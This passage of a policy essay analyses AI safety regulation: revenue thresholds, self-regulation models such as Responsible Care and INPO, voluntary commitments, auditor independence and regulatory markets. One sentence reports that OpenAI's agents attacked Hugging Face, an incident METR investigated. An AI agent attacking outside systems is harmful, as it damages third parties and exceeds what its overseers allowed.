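A company whose revenue goes just past the $500 million threshold owes the $5 million. With a 20 per cent profit margin, it needs another $25 million in sales to earn that back, so it might hold back sales to stay below the threshold. But a developer that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about four weeks, so the effect on a fast-growing company is small. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, which gives companies time to prepare. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't get under the threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

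As computing costs fall, the rules can cover companies legislators didn't have in mind. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $17 million after six. California's and New York's revenue tests would still exempt a small developer from the heavier duties, but the EU's systemic-risk tier has no revenue test. At current prices, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so a $5 million duty would already add more than a third to the bill. The Commission can raise the threshold, and a small developer's prospects depend heavily on whether it does.

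Legislators can also move a threshold in either direction, as New York did. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions. An assessor should work out who would be covered today and in five years, and who can change the threshold.

Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download, may be unable to meet some duties however much they spend. OpenAI can withdraw a dangerous model or block a criminal from using it because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls, but a developer whose model a million people have downloaded can do neither. A duty to withdraw dangerous models would therefore favour closed developers, even if its drafters never considered competition. It might still be justified if downloaded models are more dangerous,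 but supporters would have to show that the added safety is worth the lost competition. Publishing a safety report, by contrast, costs open and closed developers about the same.

Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are mostly outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A start-up could still pay through higher prices. But if a developer with $50 billion in revenue passed on the whole $5 million, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay only about $100 more. Losing access to a new model for three months would probably cost it far more.

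SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), so an assessor should ask whether a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the original developer's computing. Even if it must, the start-up avoids the heavier duties until its revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original.

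Audits could shut out challengers if few auditors are qualified, even if those auditors are independent. The newsletter amuse on X compares the risk to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. An AI company with a year's worth of cash would use up most of the money during a wait that long. If three auditors can each complete four audits a year and the law requires fifteen, the backlog grows by three audits a year, and a large developer with an auditor on retainer can avoid the queue. The newsletter suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one auditor to another. Both ideas would help, but an exemption for small developers would help more. The problem doesn't arise under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither makes a developer wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

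### Gains that never appear as compliance costs

Critics who look only at compliance costs can miss larger benefits to big companies, the clearest of which is a limit on liability. Suppose a large developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $50 million. A law that caps damages at $1 billion reduces this to $10 million and gives the developer less reason to be careful. Even if the same law imposes the $5 million duty, the developer gains an expected $35 million each year, while people its models might injure lose $40 million in expected compensation.

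The cap doesn't help a start-up with $20 million in assets, which could never have paid $1 billion. A liability limit can therefore favour large firms even if it applies equally to everyone. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models. But the law doesn't cap developers' existing liability either.

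Uniform rules also save companies money, though the largest companies don't always gain most. If following fifty states' laws costs $2 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million and 0.004 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. Critics who say that fixed costs hurt small firms should accept that removing those costs helps such firms. But an exempt start-up would gain nothing if Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it has no heavy duties under either. Most of that saving would go to large developers. Morrison Foerster similarly said that New York's amendment may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

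A rule can also raise sales by making customers trust the product, as the meatpackers of 1906 hoped federal inspection would. If safety audits raised sales by just 0.1 per cent at a company with $50 billion in sales and a 20 per cent profit margin, it would earn an extra $10 million, twice the cost of the duty. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, customers can also gain despite higher prices if a change makes the product more valuable to them. But exempt firms might lose business because they have no audit to show. Legislators could let small developers volunteer for the audit at a subsidised price.

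### A checklist for finding the winners

An assessor can put the same questions to any rule, including one whose sponsor is a small company.

| Question | Favours incumbents | Favours challengers | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the cost vary with size? | Small firms pay a fixed cost | Only large firms pay | Too small to affect anyone's plans |
| Who would close or stay out? | A rival the assessor can describe | Nobody, and new firms find it easier to enter | Nobody |
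| Who will be covered in five years? | Many new or small firms | Only the largest firms | About the same mix as today |
| Can open-weight developers comply? | No, or only at much greater cost | Yes, and more cheaply than closed ones | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Who waits for audits or approval? | Mainly newcomers | Only the largest firms | Nobody |
| Whom will customers prefer? | Firms with an official approval that others can't get | Exempt firms, if they can sell sooner or more cheaply | No change |
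| Who gains from liability limits and replaced laws? | Mainly large firms | Mainly small firms | The rule contains neither |

The assessor should put a dollar figure or a length of delay next to each answer where possible, because one large effect can outweigh six small ones. SB 53 is close to neutral, with a slight advantage for challengers. It spares small firms most of its duties, makes nobody wait for approval and doesn't limit liability, but a cost of around $5 million would barely affect the leaders. If Congress copied its duties and added the $1 billion cap on damages, the federal law would favour the largest developers, even though start-ups would pay no more to comply.

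## Judging rules that the industry writes and enforces itself

Laws like SB 53 bind developers whether or not they agree. Companies also write safety rules for themselves, and anyone judging these rules has to ask why a company would keep a costly rule it is free to drop. The answer depends on which of four kinds of self-regulation the rule belongs to.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What a company risks by breaking them | Example |
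|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The companies, sometimes with a government | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | White House AI commitments of 2023 |
| Industry code | A trade association | Pressure from other members | Responsible Care in chemicals, before its reform |
| Industry body with sanctions | A body the companies fund | Bad grades, dearer insurance | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
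| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with a public regulator's approval | Fines or expulsion | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |

### Why companies might police themselves, and why they might not

Companies usually understand their technology better than officials do, and they can act faster. American utilities set up their nuclear safety institute in the same year as the accident that prompted it, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass.

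Companies also have a selfish reason to care how their competitors behave. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failing to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

The same shared reputation tempts each company to leave the work to others, as Olson's theory would predict. A company will take a precaution if

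s × B + q × F ≥ c

Here c is what the precaution costs the company, B is the expected loss it saves the whole industry, and s is the company's share of that saving. F is the penalty for skipping the precaution, and q is the chance that somebody notices.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and each can spend $30 million on a precaution that saves the industry $100 million. If all ten spend the money, each firm gains $100 million for its $30 million. But a firm acting alone gets back only $10 million, so without a penalty none of them will take the precaution. An expected penalty of $20 million would change that. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the penalty itself has to be $80 million.

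B includes only the industry's own losses. Harm to neighbours or customers counts only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, lost sales or new laws, so companies may choose standards that protect little besides their reputation.

A weak code can also do harm by delaying a law. Suppose a code prevents $20 million of harm a year and a law would prevent $100 million. Without the code, Congress would pass the law in two years. If Congress waits a third year because of the code, the public gains $40 million in the first two years and loses $80 million in the third.

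### Responsible Care

In the 1980s the American chemical industry had a bad reputation that no single company could repair, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the country's chemicals, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join it.

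Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. The association, whose approach to enforcement a member of its board called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply.

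In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

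The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others in their line of business. After joining, they cleaned up more slowly than non-members, controlling for size, visibility and earlier emissions. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test had little power to detect a difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, but is weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

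The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

In two studies from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants, but reduced its accidents by about two thirds. A likely reason is that s in the inequality above is larger for accidents, which damage the company's own equipment and injure its own staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

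Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified free riding and other weaknesses in the programme, and the association eventually changed it. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative saying that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. In the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Nick Basta later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable, even if it had started as a way to head off regulation. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. That research depended on emissions reports required by law, so government regulation helped expose the weakness of the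 voluntary scheme.

### The nuclear institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to raise standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends a team into each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. Each team gives the plant a numerical grade and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. At a yearly conference, the heads of all the utilities learn how each plant did. The public doesn't see the grades, which makes plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes.

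James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because of this pressure from other companies and partly because insurance rates depend on a plant's performance. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other reactor, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. The nuclear advocate Jack Devanney argues that this requirement made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

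INPO's oversight is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, inspects them and imposes fines, as the GAO, Congress's auditor, described in 1991. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment, and the chief executive soon retired.

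Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success. He called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox quote. He also noted that INPO had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care, and that regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility with a local monopoly could spend more on safety without losing customers to a cheaper rival. The economists Wolak and Taylor also credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

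INPO's effect is hard to measure, because every American nuclear operator joined and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. The engineer David Lochbaum (2008) argued that it often failed. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must have fallen below INPO's standards first. He cited long shutdowns at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan as cases that INPO should have corrected earlier. These cases show that INPO can't replace the NRC, but not how often it succeeded, since a list of shutdowns leaves out plants that improved in time.

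After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Evidence from other industries also suggests that the regulator matters. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants that had committed without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through, perhaps because a threatened company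 may promise anything to end the threat. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through, although they had the most to improve.

Together, these studies suggest four conditions for successful self-regulation. Observable conduct raises q in the inequality, a penalty for failing or leaving raises F, and losses shared across the industry raise s × B. The fourth condition, a credible public regulator, can raise both q and F.

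| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can observe conduct | Emissions only, through federal reports | Yes, through inspections inside plants | Partly, since companies choose most of what they show |
| Failing or leaving is costly | No | Yes, through insurance and pressure from other utilities | Rarely |
| A public regulator can step in | On pollution law, but not on the codes | Yes, up to closing the plant | In some states, with limited powers |
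| One company's accident hurts the rest | Through the industry's reputation | Through reputation, new rules and a shared bill | Uncertain |

The last AI entry is uncertain because a disaster at one company might turn the public and Congress against every developer, or it might send that company's customers to its competitors. Congress could make frontier developers share the losses by requiring them to contribute to a common fund for accident victims, as Price-Anderson does for reactors. Each developer would then lose money if another's carelessness caused an accident.

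### The commitments of 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

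*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looks for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every test. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

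Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The study gives the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent matches the company scores it describes.

The scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company might protect its model weights well without saying how, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Many companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound simply because they had no models that produced either. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. It shows that a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider often couldn't tell whether the companies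 had kept their word.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 as an industry association for frontier safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments and helps members share information about risks.

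The gap doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour, because all six were also among the first seven to sign the White House commitments and are large companies with staff to write safety reports. The Forum can't send inspectors into a member's offices or make a member's insurance more expensive, so it resembles Responsible Care before its reform more than it resembles INPO. Its small membership is still an advantage, since six companies can monitor one another more easily than 180 can, provided they agree to give each other access.

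### Company frameworks and the cost of pausing

Leading developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each would require. In the 2023 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. If it lacks a significant lead over competitors, Anthropic no longer promises to pause. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

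OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The inequality can explain both changes. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business and save the industry $5 billion in expected losses. If the developer receives a fifth of that saving, pausing still leaves it $1 billion worse off. It would then pause only if breaking its pledge cost it at least $1 billion, and bad publicity is unlikely to cost that much.

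Anthropic's defenders can say that a promise the company would not keep is worthless and that replacing it was more honest, while critics can reply that the company dropped the pledge just as it was becoming expensive. Both may be right, so an assessor should give little weight to a voluntary safeguard in the baseline if the company could save a lot of money by dropping it.

SB 53 makes such frameworks harder to abandon quietly. Large developers must follow the framework they publish and explain any major change within 30 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This moves the frameworks towards supervised self-regulation. But the developer still decides most of the commitments in its framework, so Anthropic could remove its pledge to pause without breaking the law.

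### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them hacking other systems.
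2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests.

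Officials met the six signatories on 3 December and announced the first deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. A company can therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check.

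Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and publicly verifiable. The accord is better aimed than the 2023 commitments, since its signatories include the largest American developers. The December deadlines make parts of it precise, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by then. But the four layers don't require a company to publish what the auditor finds.

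INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so secrecy alone would not make the accord fail. Under INPO, though, other utilities and insurers learn how a nuclear plant performed, and they can make a bad grade expensive. Under the accord, the audit report goes to the company's own board. The accord would be much more like INPO if the six companies showed one another their audits and an insurer used them to set premiums.

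It would still lack an equivalent of the NRC. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies may keep promises made without a threat, but are more likely to do so under close surveillance. The accord involves no threat, but it also lacks close surveillance.

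The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a signatory later opposes a bill requiring the same audits, legislators can ask what has changed. If Congress drops such a bill because the accord exists, anyone judging the accord has to weigh its benefits against those the law would have brought.

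### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the accord by proposing that leading developers coordinate how fast they advance. This addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, because a company that pauses loses far fewer customers if its competitors pause too.

Suppose two developers can each release a new model now or spend three more months testing it.

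| | Other developer releases now | Other developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | $8 billion | $14 billion |
| **Wait** | $4 billion | $10 billion |

Each cell shows what a developer earns from its own choice in the left-hand column. A developer earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release now and earn $8 billion each. If they could make a binding agreement to wait, each would earn $10 billion and the public would get better-tested models.

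The table doesn't show where the extra $2 billion comes from. It might come from avoiding expensive accidents, or from customers who pay high prices for old models while the companies hold back better ones. In the second case, the agreement is a cartel.

The American Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. An association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

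A 1969 case is even closer to Amodei's proposal. The big American carmakers had agreed to cooperate on pollution controls, and the Justice Department accused them of using that agreement to delay installing the controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Antitrust law also limits how far trade associations can punish their members, which King and Lenox give as one reason Responsible Care lacked penalties.

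Without an antitrust exemption, each developer can slow down on its own, and developers can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. They can usually share information about safety flaws and agree on testing methods, provided this doesn't become a way to fix prices or exclude rivals. An agreement on when to train or release models is legally much riskier. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, but customers and competitors could still sue. For firm protection, developers would need an act of Congress or an existing exemption, such as the one in the Defense Production Act for agreements that the government approves and supervises.

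Sacks, who accused the companies of wanting a cartel, is right that any company can slow down without permission, and that a private agreement to do so would have the legal form of a cartel. But the table shows why a company might sincerely want to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, so a request for an exemption is weak evidence of bad faith. It is also weak evidence of good faith, because Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made the proposal, as Karpf noted, and a general slowdown could preserve its lead.

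Altman's and Musk's support for the essay doesn't answer the charge, since members of a cartel also agree with one another. Amodei's November principles for legislation are a better answer. If Congress set the pace by law, the companies would not need a private agreement, although they could still lobby over the law's terms.

An assessor can judge a pacing rule by its text. A rule that is mainly about safety would:

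- limit only the most capable models and let smaller developers catch up
- leave prices and customers out of any discussion between the companies
- let a public official, and not the companies, decide when the slowdown ends
- tie that decision to safeguards that outsiders can test

Government supervision may not stop such a rule from turning into a cartel. In 1948 Congress exempted trucking companies from antitrust law so that they could set their rates together, supervised by a federal commission. The arrangement kept rates high for three decades, until the reforms of 1980 began to dismantle it. An exemption for AI developers should therefore expire after a year or two unless Congress renews it, so that the companies have to show why they still need it.

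## Checking who audits, who pays them and who can intervene

An AI safety law could fail in enforcement, as the supervision of trucking rates did. Even a law with sound duties and fair thresholds does little for the public if the people who check compliance depend on the companies they check.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and would replace it after a harsh report. If the auditor expects four more years of work, a harsh report loses it $8 million, while a lenient one costs it nothing unless somebody finds out. Now suppose a public office repeats one audit in five, and an auditor caught hiding a fault loses $50 million of business. Leniency then has an expected cost of $10 million, more than the $8 million the auditor would lose by reporting honestly.

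### Changing who pays the auditor

Economists tested this idea on pollution audits in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made its more polluting plants hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Half of them, chosen at random, got a new system with four parts:

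1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000, which was less than it usually cost to take the readings properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

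Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but when engineers repeated the readings, 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

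The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The fall shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, so a few very dirty plants account for much of it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The experiment shows that formal safeguards were not enough. Before it began, Gujarat already certified its auditors, stopped them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and threatened to decertify those who filed false reports. The pollution board also had real power over the plants, and cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Because the plants got all four changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

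AI audits would be harder to repeat than chimney tests, where a second engineer can sample the same chimney with the same instrument. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a re-check would have to compare their methods and evidence as well as their conclusions.

### How credit ratings failed

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade the risk that a borrower won't repay. Until about 1970 investors paid for these grades, and then the agencies began to charge the borrowers. The system failed in stages:

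1. From 1975, US regulators used the grades of recognised agencies in their rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. Sellers of debt therefore needed a good grade.
2. Banks that bundled home loans into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous.
3. A few banks arranged most of these deals, so an agency that was strict with one bank could lose a large part of its income.
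4. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis.
5. House prices fell, and 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that had received the top grade that year later lost it.

Who paid seems to have affected the grades. S&P started charging corporate borrowers in 1974, four years after Moody's. John Jiang and two colleagues found in 2012 that Moody's had given the same bonds higher grades than S&P while only Moody's charged the borrower, and that the gap closed when S&P began charging borrowers too. The agencies' models also contributed to the failure by underestimating how far house prices could fall nationwide.

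In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to deals, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. In the final law, Congress replaced this plan with a study. Borrowers still usually choose and pay the agency.

### What Illinois and California require

The first American laws on AI audits also let the developer choose its auditor. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the only one that makes audits compulsory. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds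 that the audits start in 2028 and that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication.

DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep a full copy while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably demand it during a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect that the published version left out something important.

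California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will approve "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire these organisations, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but a developer can still reward leniency by hiring the same organisation again. The agency can withdraw its approval over misleading reports or conflicts of interest.

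The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of compliance with California's AI laws. From 2029, anyone who sells these audits must be registered with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check systems they helped to build or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. People who worked for the developer on the matter under review must wait 12 months before auditing it. Legislators removed a clause that would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the developer, so an auditor can write a lenient report and then immediately apply for a job there.

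The two California laws resemble the system Gujarat had before the experiment. Both laws set standards for auditors and allow bad ones to be removed, but they don't provide for random assignment, central payment or routine re-checks.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Townhall quotes Amodei as promising them "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Evaluators working there could notice problems that a company leaves out of the documents it prepares for a yearly audit. But the company can revoke their access, and evaluators who work beside a team for a year may start to see problems the way the team does.

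The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners inside large banks. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong, and he reported that they had deferred too much to the banks. To guard against similar deference, an agreement with an AI evaluator should let the evaluator publish findings without the company's permission, require it to rotate its staff, and limit the company's power to end the arrangement.

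Sacks objected to METR, the non-profit that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Townhall column named two of those investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, as major donors to AI safety groups and predicted that METR would be chosen as an evaluator, but it didn't identify any payment from either man to METR. It also wrongly said that Moskovitz had led Anthropic's first major funding round, which Tallinn led.

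METR's disclosures address part of the charge. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and METR announced in 2024 that it had won support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. But METR doesn't mention investors in its ban on donations, so the ban doesn't address the complaint about Tallinn and Moskovitz.

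METR also relies on developers for access and for large amounts of free computing. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A developer could withdraw access or credits after a harsh report, and that may threaten METR's independence more immediately than its donors do.

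METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and received equity there. Barnes wrote that she made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80 per cent of it. The equity gave her a stake in Anthropic's main competitor, so it doesn't support the claim that she would favour Anthropic.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for counting a missing survey answer as a negative one, and said the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still thought the report overlooked a way AI could speed up AI research. In another project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. METR (2026)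 says the companies could decide which confidential evidence it disclosed, but had no editorial control.

These reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but not that it treats Anthropic as strictly as other companies. To prove their case, Sacks and other critics would have to show how much of METR's budget comes from Anthropic's investors, and that METR judges Anthropic more gently than OpenAI on comparable evidence. METR could publish the large donations it receives, its employees' financial interests and a list of who stayed out of which review. An evaluator with different funders could provide stronger evidence than any of this by repeating a random sample of METR's tests and checking whether METR's results favoured Anthropic.

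### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which licensed private regulators compete for AI companies as customers. The government would set the safety targets, require every company to hire a regulator and supervise the regulators. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would produce better tests than a government agency could develop alone.

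California considered something similar. An early version of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify developers and decertify models that failed to meet their requirements, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. A later version included a new state commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The signed law has no commission and doesn't let the private bodies certify or decertify models.

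The ratings agencies show how competition can reward leniency, so it matters a great deal how regulators are paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay them. In the paper's model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see this choice, then decide whether to take safety precautions or skip them to get ahead of competitors. In the cases that matter most, companies take precautions only if they face good tests.

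A bounty pays the regulator for catching unsafe companies. A vigilant incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose good tests cost $10 million and the payment is $12 million. If every company is safe, a regulator that runs the tests loses $10 million under the bounty and gains $2 million under the vigilant incentive.

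| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | Take precautions | −$10 million | $2 million |
| No real tests | Skip precautions | $0 | $0 |

The bounty, which pays the regulator for catching unsafe companies, fails because good tests deter unsafe behaviour and leave the regulator with nobody to catch. The regulator then drops the tests to save money, and the companies return to unsafe behaviour. The vigilant incentive instead pays the regulator for preventing unsafe behaviour.

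More generally, a vigilant incentive works if

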